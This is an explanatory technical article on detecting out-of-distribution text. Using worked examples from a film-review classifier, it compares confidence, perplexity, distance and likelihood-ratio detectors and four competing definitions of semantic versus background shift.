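# Background shift and semantic shift in text: how they are defined and why the definition matters

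## Unfamiliar text and the detectors that look for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the system using the model can handle them more carefully. Text can differ from the training data in two broad ways. In background shift, the subject matter, style or source of the text changes, but the model still has to answer the same question. In semantic shift, the correct answer is one that the training data did not cover. Researchers disagree about how to define these shifts precisely, and the definition they choose affects which detection methods appear to work.

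### A classifier and five unfamiliar texts

A text classifier takes a text and picks one label from a fixed list, its label set. Developers supply training examples, each a text with its correct label, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until the classifier reproduces those labels well. The classifier learns an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given text $x$.

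Researchers in this field often start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the base version) that represents the text. Fine-tuning such a model means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. To build a classifier, developers usually add an output layer and adjust the weights so that the correct labels receive higher probability.

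Suppose a film website fine-tunes a classifier on full-length reviews by its users, each marked positive or negative. Five new texts then arrive:

- (A) A book review: "Beautifully written, and the last chapter is the best thing in it."
- (B) A slang-filled tweet about a film: "ngl that movie slapped, going again fri."
- (C) A request for a ticket refund: "My screening was cancelled. How do I get my money back?"
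- (D) A film review, minimally edited to reverse its verdict: a user wrote that the plot was gripping from the first scene, and an editor changed "gripping" to "tedious".
- (E) A neutral film review: "It runs for two hours and follows one family over a summer."

Texts A, B and D each have a correct answer in the label set. C and E do not, although E is about a film and reads much like the training data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, use similar cases. They contrast film reviews with book reviews, where words of praise such as "beautifully" apply to both, and describe a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Their experiments also include film reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse the label, as in D.

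### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and abstention

A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the data used to train the model for its task. Formally, the training pairs are samples from some distribution $p(x, y)$, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to decide whether a new text came from that distribution too. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) point out in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that the relevant data are those of the task, not the much larger corpus used to pretrain the underlying language model. RoBERTa may have seen millions of informal sentences about films, but Text B is still unfamiliar to a classifier fine-tuned only on long reviews.

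A single text rarely settles the matter by itself, because a distribution over texts gives at least a little probability to almost anything. Detectors therefore compute a score $S(x)$, higher for more familiar texts, and compare it with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \gamma, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

Developers commonly set $\gamma$ so that 95% of ID texts pass. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because developers can't know in advance what unfamiliar texts will appear.

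A flagged text gives the system a reason to abstain, that is, to withhold a prediction. A chatbot might then ask a clarifying question or reply "I don't know", and a medical system might pass the case to a doctor. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" to mean a large language model's refusal to provide an answer.

The argument for abstaining on unfamiliar input is that models make more mistakes there and their own probabilities often don't reflect this. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering model on one dataset and tested it on an even mixture of that dataset and another. The system answered only when its highest answer probability reached a threshold. It could answer only 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct, because the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar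 half. They then trained a second, small model to predict the first one's errors, using some familiar questions and some from a third dataset. This raised the share of questions answered at the same accuracy to 56%. A perfect predictor of errors would have raised it to 75%.

Predicting errors is a different task from detecting unfamiliar text. Kamath and colleagues argue that abstaining on every outlier would be too conservative, since models answer a fair number of OOD questions correctly. The film classifier may well label the book review correctly. If it does, a detector that flags the review has correctly detected unfamiliar text, but the website loses a correct answer.

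### Classifier confidence

The simplest familiarity score comes from the classifier itself. For each label $k$ the network outputs a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

The score, called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the highest of these probabilities. If the film classifier gives a text a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.10, so the score is about 0.90. With two labels, the score cannot fall below 0.5. The classifier must label the refund request positive or negative, so at best its score will be close to 0.5.

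Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and acknowledged its weakness. The exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score is still usable because confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified ones, so ranking inputs by confidence can help separate the two even when the confidence values themselves are misleading.

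Confidence requires labelled texts to train the classifier. It takes no extra work after that, and it works even for someone who can see only the model's output probabilities.

### Language-model perplexity

A second family of scores leaves the labels aside and asks how predictable the text is. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and gives each one a probability based on those before it. Perplexity averages over these probabilities:

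$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right\}, \qquad S_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \frac{1}{\text{PPL}(x)}.$$

If a model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means familiar text. The formulas printed in two of the original papers give the inverse of perplexity, so a high score means familiar text. Arora and colleagues call their score perplexity but leave out the minus sign that would make it so. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) writes the score explicitly as $1/\text{PPL}$.

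The averaging matters because every additional token lowers the total probability of a text. Reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, average 230 tokens in the version that Chen and colleagues used, while those in SST-2, another collection, average 19. At a log-probability of −3 per token, a review of average length totals −690 in IMDB and −57 in SST-2, although both are equally predictable per token. When Arora and colleagues used the unaveraged total with IMDB as the familiar data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar data, the detector scored the SST-2 review as more familiar than the IMDB review in almost every pair.

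This score needs ID texts but no labels. Both groups fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the ID texts so that the score would measure how predictable a text is by the standards of that dataset. Every word affects the score, even if it has no bearing on the verdict. The slang in B should therefore raise perplexity sharply, while the edit in D should barely change it because it replaces only one word of an otherwise ordinary film review.

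### Embedding distance

The third family measures how far a text's embedding lies from those of the training texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the version that uses Mahalanobis distance, originally for images. Write $z$ for the embedding of the new text, $\mu_c$ for the average embedding of the training texts with label $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how the embeddings spread around their class averages. The score is

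$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to displacements in directions where the training texts vary more. In a direction with variance 4, a displacement of 2 adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the distance. In a direction with variance 0.25, the same displacement adds 16.

Lee and colleagues assume that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives exactly a softmax classifier. Expanding the squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding $z$ to a class mean produces a term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect confidence. That term grows as $z$ moves away from the centre of the embedding space. An input far from all the training data can therefore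 lie far from the boundary between labels and receive high confidence, even though its Mahalanobis distance is large.

The method needs labelled texts for the class averages, and enough of them to estimate $\Sigma$. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 768 texts has no inverse. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on requests to a digital assistant, with five examples per class. When they estimated $\Sigma$ from 60 texts, the detector ranked 85% of ID–OOD pairs correctly. With the same fine-tuning but 30,000 texts for the covariance, it ranked 99% correctly, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 texts. They also found that blending the estimated matrix with a simple diagonal one partly makes up for scarce data.

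Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption, which the embeddings in their image experiments failed in a statistical test. They scale every embedding to length one, find the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$, and use the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

Chen and colleagues apply a variant of the nearest-neighbour score to text, averaging the distances to the ten nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score needs no class averages or covariance matrix, but the system has to store the embeddings of the training texts and search them for each new input. The score needs labels only if developers use an embedding model fine-tuned with labels.

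That choice affects both distances. Uppaal and colleagues found that a pre-trained model places texts from one domain in a separate cluster, and that fine-tuning splits this cluster into one per label. A book review might be far from film reviews in the pre-trained model's space but close to the positive ones in the fine-tuned model's space.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector by mixing ID and OOD texts and checking how well its score separates them. They usually summarize the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD text as more unfamiliar than a random ID text. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

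A detector might rank 20 film reviews (ID) and 20 other texts (OOD) from most to least familiar in this order: 10 ID, 2 OOD, 9 ID, 17 OOD, 1 ID, 1 OOD. There are 400 ways to pair an ID text with an OOD text. The first ten ID texts rank above all 20 OOD texts, which makes 200 correctly ordered pairs. The next nine each rank above 18 OOD texts, adding 162 pairs, and the last ranks above one, adding one more. The AUROC is 363/400, or about 91%.

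Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small classifier on IMDB and used its confidence to detect product reviews, a case close to text A, with an AUROC of 95%. Results can be much lower with other models and datasets. When Arora and colleagues used a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier to detect reviews of businesses, the AUROC was only 67%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed detector uses one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single strict setting, where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower values are better. In the example, accepting 95% of the ID texts means accepting 19 of 20. The threshold that does this also accepts the first two OOD texts, so FPR95 is 2/20, or 10%.

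How common OOD texts are matters a great deal in practice, but neither measure depends on it. If 10 of the 1,000 texts the website receives are OOD, the detector at this threshold catches about 9 of them but also rejects about 50 ordinary film reviews.

More confusingly, papers use two opposite conventions for the 95% figure. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and Chen and colleagues count ID inputs as the positives, as in the calculation above. They report the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Arora and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so they report the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both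 call their figure FAR95, even though the two figures measure different things.

Swapping the convention leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 a lot. To reject 19 of the 20 OOD texts in the example, the detector must also reject ten of the 20 film reviews, so FPR95 rises from 10% to 50%. Talur and colleagues report both versions for their detector with the 60-text covariance estimate. It accepted 75% of OOD requests under the first convention and rejected 38% of ID requests under the second. Used without qualification, FPR95 means the first version, the share of OOD texts accepted.

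## Four definitions of semantic shift and where they disagree

Before testing a detector, researchers have to decide which texts count as OOD. To compare semantic shifts with background shifts, they also need a rule for telling the two apart. They have used at least four such rules. Each uses "semantic" in a different sense, and they give different classifications of the five texts that reached the film website.

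### Parts of the input

The first definition comes from research on bacteria. A classifier trained on DNA fragments can identify only bacteria that biologists have already discovered, but most genomic sequences probably belong to unknown ones. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to detect fragments from these unknown bacteria. They used 10 classes discovered before 2011 as ID and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. Each fragment was a string of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T.

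They started with a language model trained on the ID fragments, with single letters as tokens. The likelihood of a fragment (its total probability under this model) was only slightly better than guessing as a familiarity score, with an AUROC of 62.6%.

The cause was GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and the likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on it. A fragment from an unknown bacterium could score higher than one from a known bacterium because of its GC-content, even if it contained none of the patterns that distinguish the known bacteria.

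Ren and colleagues therefore treated each input as a combination of two components. The background component follows general statistics of the whole population, such as GC-content. The semantic component consists of patterns specific to the ID data. In a genome these are motifs, which are short recurring sequences, and in an image they are the objects in front of the backdrop. For text, they suggested that the background is stop words, which are very frequent words such as "the" and "of", and that the remaining words are semantic. They ran no experiments on text.

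If the two components are independent, the likelihood is a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S),$$

where $x_B$ is the background part of the input and $x_S$ the semantic part. The aim is to get rid of the first factor. Nobody knows which letters belong to which part, so Ren and colleagues used a second model. They copied the training fragments, replaced a random share of the letters (10–20% worked well in most experiments), and trained the same kind of model on the result. The replacements break up the motifs but have much less effect on the overall mix of letters, so the second model learns mainly the background. The new score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

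$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. If both predict the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term remains. For example, if both models give a letter a probability of 0.3, that letter adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the score. If the original model gives a letter inside a motif a probability of 0.9 and the background model gives it 0.3, that letter adds $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

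The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria from 62.6% to 75.5%, partly because Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings using OOD data, namely bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The improvement on images was much larger. A model trained on small pictures of clothes gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes, because the black pixels around the digits are easy to predict. Likelihood had an AUROC of 8.9%, far worse than guessing, and the ratio raised it to 99.4%.

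Other researchers later applied the ratio to text. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, worked with requests to a digital assistant and trained the background model on sentences in which they had replaced random words. They found the ratio much more effective than plain likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a fine-tuned language model with the pre-trained model it came from. They used the pre-trained model as the background, so they didn't need corrupted text.

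Ren and colleagues used the split between background and semantic components to explain why likelihood fails and how to fix it. They used a different rule to decide which inputs the detector should find, counting an input as OOD if its class was missing from the training data.

### The label set

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, used missing classes to define semantic shift itself. Write $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}$ for the set of classes in the training data and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}}$ for the classes of the new inputs. The shift is semantic if the two sets have no members in common:

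$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{new}} = \varnothing.$$

If the classes are the same but the inputs take a different form, such as sketches instead of photographs, the shift is non-semantic.

Hsu and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and several visual styles. They divided the classes into groups A and B and trained a classifier only on photographs of group A. Photographs of group B then had new classes in the old style, sketches of group A had old classes in a new style, and sketches of group B had new classes in a new style. They also ran the test with infographics and quick doodles in place of sketches. The table shows the AUROC (%) of three detectors. The last is their own, a modified classifier with a separate learned term for how familiar an input is.

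| OOD images | What is new | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, group B | Classes | 75.1 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, group A | Style | 75.5 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, group B | Both | 81.8 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, group A | Style | 79.6 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, group B | Both | 82.1 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Doodles, group A | Style | 78.8 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
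| Doodles, group B | Both | 80.5 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

Hsu and colleagues concluded that new classes alone are hardest to detect, a new style alone is easier, and the two together are easiest. The results from their own detector fit this order well. With classifier confidence, however, new classes and sketches were almost equally hard to detect (75.1% and 75.5%), and with Mahalanobis distance, the infographics and doodles were slightly harder to detect when their classes were also new. The order also depends on how big each change is. A doodle looks very different from a photograph, but a subtler change of style, such as a different camera, might well be harder to detect than a new class.

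The label-set rule has become the usual definition. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) adopted it for text in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*. In their formal definition, the training data have classes $1$ to $K$, and the test data have one more, $K+1$, for every class not seen in training. A good system assigns each text from a known class to that class and every other text to $K+1$. Lang and colleagues count changes of domain or style as non-semantic and mostly leave them aside. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described detecting new classes as the mainstream of the field and advised researchers to choose OOD datasets whose labels do not overlap with the training labels.

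Yang and colleagues' formula for semantic shift, $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, is looser than this advice because it covers any change in the distribution of labels. Suppose half the reviews in the film website's training data are negative, and after a run of bad films 80% of new reviews are negative. This change satisfies the formula, but it is not a semantic shift under the label-set rule because no new class has appeared.

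Recent papers on images still use the rule. *ClusterMine* (2025) defines semantic shift by label sets with no overlap. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as the appearance of classes not seen in training, and treat a change of background as a different kind of shift. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, state the same definition but don't use it for their own benchmark, because they study models that handle images and text together and have no fixed list of classes, which makes it impossible to check whether a class is missing. They instead count an object as semantically OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. Hsu and colleagues would call a familiar object in an unusual form a non-semantic shift.

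### Label features

Arora and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the features of a text that vary with the label, and background shift as a change in the features that don't.

Arora and colleagues took the division into background and semantic components from Ren and colleagues but made it depend on the class label. For Ren and colleagues, a component is semantic if it is specific to the in-distribution data, whether or not it helps to tell one class from another. Arora and colleagues also allow for shifts in which both kinds of feature change, and classify these by the more prominent change.

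### Conditional probabilities

The fourth rule is older than the other three and comes from general work on classifiers whose test data differ from their training data. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers were using different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. Some of the definitions they collected for covariate shift even contradicted each other. They proposed to define each type by how the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. This distribution has two factors:

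$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For instance, the film website might start to get more reviews of documentaries, but a given review would still get the same label. In concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same but $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same text gets a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

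Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserved the term covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, such as fraud detection, where what a customer does determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis the label causes the input, since a disease produces symptoms. The natural factors are then $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y)$, and the counterpart of covariate shift is prior probability shift, in which some diseases become more common but each still produces the same symptoms. The run of bad films above is a prior probability shift. In film reviews, the causation can go in either direction. A reviewer's opinion produces the text, but if an annotator reads the text and marks it positive or negative, the text produces the label.

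Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this case was rare and considered it impossible to solve at the time. It may be less rare in text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that a change of domain often alters $p(y \mid x)$ by accident, although by convention it classes such a change as covariate shift if the task stays the same. It also describes a remedy: adding the domain to the input. If each review begins with "software" or "mascara", the two uses of "it doesn't run" become different inputs with different labels, and $p(y \mid x)$ no longer has to change.

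*ClusterMine* equates covariate shift with non-semantic shift. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, do the same and also equate concept shift with semantic shift. They start from Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions, but their main example of concept shift is a classifier trained on ten classes of object and then given images from other classes. They relax the condition that $p(x)$ stays the same and require only that it stays roughly the same, because in images the labels rarely change without some change in the inputs.

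However, a new class can arrive without changing the label of any input. Suppose the people who labelled the film website's training data had been allowed to answer "neither". They would have marked a refund request "neither" then, just as they would now. The labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, but $p(x)$ has, because refund requests have started to arrive. By Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition, the arrival of a new class is therefore a covariate shift.

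If the only possible labels are "positive" and "negative", the question has no clear answer. The conditional probability is $p(x, y)/p(x)$, which is $0/0$ for a kind of text that never occurs in training. The training distribution therefore doesn't determine which label such a text should get, so there is nothing to compare the new label with.

Concept shift doesn't always match semantic shift either. If the film website begins to accept product reviews, the label for "it doesn't run" can change even though "positive" and "negative" are still the only classes. This is a concept shift, but it is non-semantic under the label-set rule because there is no new class.

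The term "label shift" is even less reliable. Yang and colleagues use it for semantic shift. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* it means a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which is concept shift. Jaziri and colleagues use it for changes such as reweighted classes and wrong labels, and distinguish it from both covariate and semantic shift.

### Sorting the five texts

A shift is a change in a distribution, so each text in the following table represents a steady stream of similar texts. The columns follow the definitions of Ren and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Most entries apply these definitions to new examples.

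| Text | Parts of the input | Label set | Label features | Conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: book review | Semantic | Non-semantic | Background | Covariate |
| B: slang tweet about a film | Mixed | Non-semantic | Mostly background | Covariate |
| C: refund request | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic | Covariate if "neither" is a possible label, otherwise undefined |
| D: film review with its verdict reversed | Hardly any shift | Non-semantic | Semantic | Covariate |
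| E: neutral film review | Hardly any shift | Semantic | Semantic | Covariate if "neither" is a possible label, otherwise undefined |

The first three rules agree only on the refund request. It lacks the usual words of a film review, has no correct label in the set, and contains no verdict on a film.

The neutral review (E) has no correct label either, so it is a semantic shift under the label-set rule. It also lacks words that express a verdict, so it is a semantic shift under Arora and colleagues' rule. But its vocabulary is typical of film reviews, so the component that Ren and colleagues call semantic has hardly changed. The label-set result also depends on something outside the text. If the website had offered its users a "neutral" button from the start, the same review would have been ordinary ID data.

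In the edited review (D), "tedious" has replaced "gripping". The correct label is now "negative", which is in the label set, and a reader who sees only the edited text would apply the same labelling rule as before. So under three of the four definitions, this is not a semantic shift. Arora and colleagues count such edits as semantic because, they say, the edits change the distribution of the features that carry the label. But "tedious" is a normal word in a negative film review, and if annotators reverse equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, "gripping" and "tedious" could end up about as common as before. The edits would then change the distribution of label features only if they produced unusual combinations, such as a long, affectionate plot summary with a single harsh adjective.

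The slang tweet (B) is harder to classify. Its casual spelling and abbreviations are a change of style, and Arora and colleagues give the move from news to tweets as an example of background shift. But "slapped" expresses the writer's opinion of the movie, and the training reviews probably use the word only for people hitting each other. The tweet therefore has at least one new label feature, and calling it background shift means judging that the change of style is bigger than the change in label features. Ren and colleagues' rule also gives a mixed result, because "movie" is typical of the training data and "slapped", in this sense, is not.

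Under the definition based on conditional probabilities, whether B includes a concept shift depends on what counts as the input $x$. If $x$ is the whole tweet, $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, because anyone who knows the slang will mark the tweet positive and would have done so before. If $x$ is only the presence of the word "slapped", a positive label has become more likely, so the shift includes a concept shift. By the same reasoning, the book review (A) is a covariate shift as long as its words of praise mean the same thing for books as for films.

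### "Film" as a semantic word and as a background word

The definitions contradict each other most directly on the book review, which is a semantic shift under Ren and colleagues' rule and a background shift under Arora and colleagues' rule. Both groups divide a text into background and semantic components, but they put words like "film" in different components.

Suppose "film" makes up 1% of the words in the training reviews but only 0.01% of the words in general English. It is 100 times as common in the reviews, so it is highly specific to the training data, and Ren and colleagues' definition makes it a semantic word. Suppose also that "film" makes up 1% of the words in both positive and negative reviews. The ratio of these frequencies is 1, so the word gives no information about whether a review is positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues' definition makes it a background word.

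The word "not" can switch the other way, from background to semantic. It is a stop word on many standard lists, which makes it background in Ren and colleagues' sense, and it isn't much more common in film reviews than in other English. But if it makes up 1% of the words in negative reviews and 0.6% in positive ones, it varies with the label, so it is semantic in Arora and colleagues' sense.

The book review uses "chapter" in place of words like "film", but it still expresses praise with "beautifully" and "best". Whether this is a semantic shift depends on whether "semantic" refers to the vocabulary specific to the training data or the vocabulary that expresses the reviewer's opinion.

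Even under Ren and colleagues' definition, how a likelihood-ratio detector treats such a text depends on the background model, because "specific to the training data" means specific compared with something else, and that model supplies the comparison. Suppose "chapter" makes up 0.001% of the words in film reviews and 0.01% of those in general English. If the background is a pre-trained language model, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, then based on frequency alone the word is ten times less likely under the film model than under the background. It therefore adds $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$ to the score and makes the review look less familiar.

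Gangal and colleagues tried several ways of corrupting the training text, one of which draws each replacement word in proportion to its frequency in that text. This keeps every word's frequency the same on average, so "chapter" still makes up about 0.001% of the corrupted text, the ratio is 1, and the word adds nothing to the score. Real language models also use context, so the actual values would differ. But with this background model the frequency of film vocabulary cancels out, much as GC-content does for bacteria, whereas with a pre-trained model it stays in the score.

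## Splitting a text into label features and background features

Under Arora, Huang and He's rule, "film" is a background word because positive and negative reviews use it equally often. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, they built the rule into a small probabilistic model and derived from it that classifier confidence should respond only to changes in the label features. Density, the probability of the whole text under the ID distribution, which perplexity estimates, should respond to any change. The derivation relies on an unstated assumption that ordinary words can violate.

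### The four assumptions

Let $\phi(x)$ be a representation of a text $x$, that is, a list of numbers describing it. Arora and colleagues assume that the list divides into two parts with no entries in common:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x),\ \phi_b(x)].$$

$\phi_s$ contains the label features and $\phi_b$ contains the background features. For the film website, $\phi_s$ might count words of praise and criticism, while $\phi_b$ might record the text's length, spelling and subject.

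They also assume that the two parts are independent:

$$p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x)).$$

Ren and colleagues had made the same assumption "for simplicity". It means that knowing one part of a text doesn't help you guess the other. Thrillers and comedies, for example, would have to be called "gripping" equally often, which they surely aren't.

The other two assumptions bring in the label. For every label $y$,

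$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)).$$

Label features are distributed differently in positive and negative reviews, while background features have the same distribution in both. A background shift is a change in $p(\phi_b(x))$, the distribution of background features, and a semantic shift is a change in $p(\phi_s(x))$, the distribution of label features. Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data, which a trained model can only estimate. In later work on text, Uppaal and colleagues also describe a text's representation as two independent and disjoint components.

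### Why confidence should ignore the background

Write $s$ for $\phi_s(x)$ and $b$ for $\phi_b(x)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(s, b \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s, b)} = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(b \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)\,p(b)} = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)} = p(y \mid s).$$

Splitting the numerator and denominator of the second expression into a label part and a background part gives the third. The background part then cancels because $p(b \mid y) = p(b)$. A classifier that had learned the exact probabilities would therefore be equally confident about two texts with the same label features, even if their backgrounds differed. For example, it would be as confident about the book review as about a film review that praised its subject in exactly the same way.

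Nothing cancels in the density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(s) + \log p(b).$$

An unusual background lowers the density just as unusual label features do, but in practice the two parts may contribute very different amounts. Most of the tokens in a 230-token film review probably have little to do with the verdict, so the background contributes most of the total.

This argument concerns the density of the complete text, but some detectors measure density or distance using features that a network learned without labels, and those features may omit the label altogether. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that when an input has two independent parts and the network's training task depends on only one of them, the most compact representation sufficient for that task contains no information about the other. In one of their examples, a network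 trained on unlabelled photographs of faces responded only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth, and a detector built on it failed to find new facial expressions. Perplexity is less prone to this problem because every word affects it.

### Five points in two dimensions

The simplest version of the model has one label feature $u$ and one background feature $v$. Suppose positive reviews centre on $(1, 0)$ and negative reviews on $(-1, 0)$, the two classes are equally common, and within each class both features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then

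$$p(\text{positive} \mid u, v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2u}}, \qquad p(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[N(u; 1) + N(u; -1)\right] N(v; 0),$$

where $N(u; m)$ is the normal density with mean $m$ and variance 1. The background feature $v$ appears in the density but not in the confidence. The last column of the table is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which here is just ordinary squared distance.

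| Point | A text that might lie there | Confidence | Density | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Typical positive film review | 0.88 | 0.0903 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Neutral film review (E) | 0.50 | 0.0965 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | Wildly enthusiastic film review | 0.9997 | 0.0009 | 9 |
| (1, 4) | Book review (A) | 0.88 | 0.00003 | 16 |
| (0, 4) | Refund request (C) | 0.50 | 0.00003 | 17 |

A density detector misses the neutral review because density is slightly higher at $(0, 0)$, where the two classes overlap and both contribute, than at the centre of the positive class. Confidence is as low as it can be at $(0, 0)$, so a confidence detector flags the review. But about 10% of ordinary film reviews in this example also have confidence below 0.6. A reviewer who loved the acting but hated the script could easily write one.

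In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A classifier may be unsure which label is right, or a user may be unsure whether the input resembles the training data. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, some of which contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these familiar but ambiguous photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

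The enthusiastic review at $(4, 0)$ causes the opposite error in a confidence detector. Its density is about a hundredth of that at $(1, 0)$, yet the classifier is almost certain of the label. Many such reviews would be a semantic shift, because they would change the distribution of the label feature, but the detector would score them as more familiar than ordinary reviews. It detects a change in label features only if the change moves texts towards the boundary between classes. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with images of textures. Their ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of stripes as about familiar photographs, and the detectors did about as well as random guessing.

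Confidence is the same at $(1, 4)$ as at $(1, 0)$, but density is about 3,000 times lower. A density detector therefore easily catches a background shift of this size, but a confidence detector cannot detect it. The refund request at $(0, 4)$ has both low confidence and low density, so both detectors catch it.

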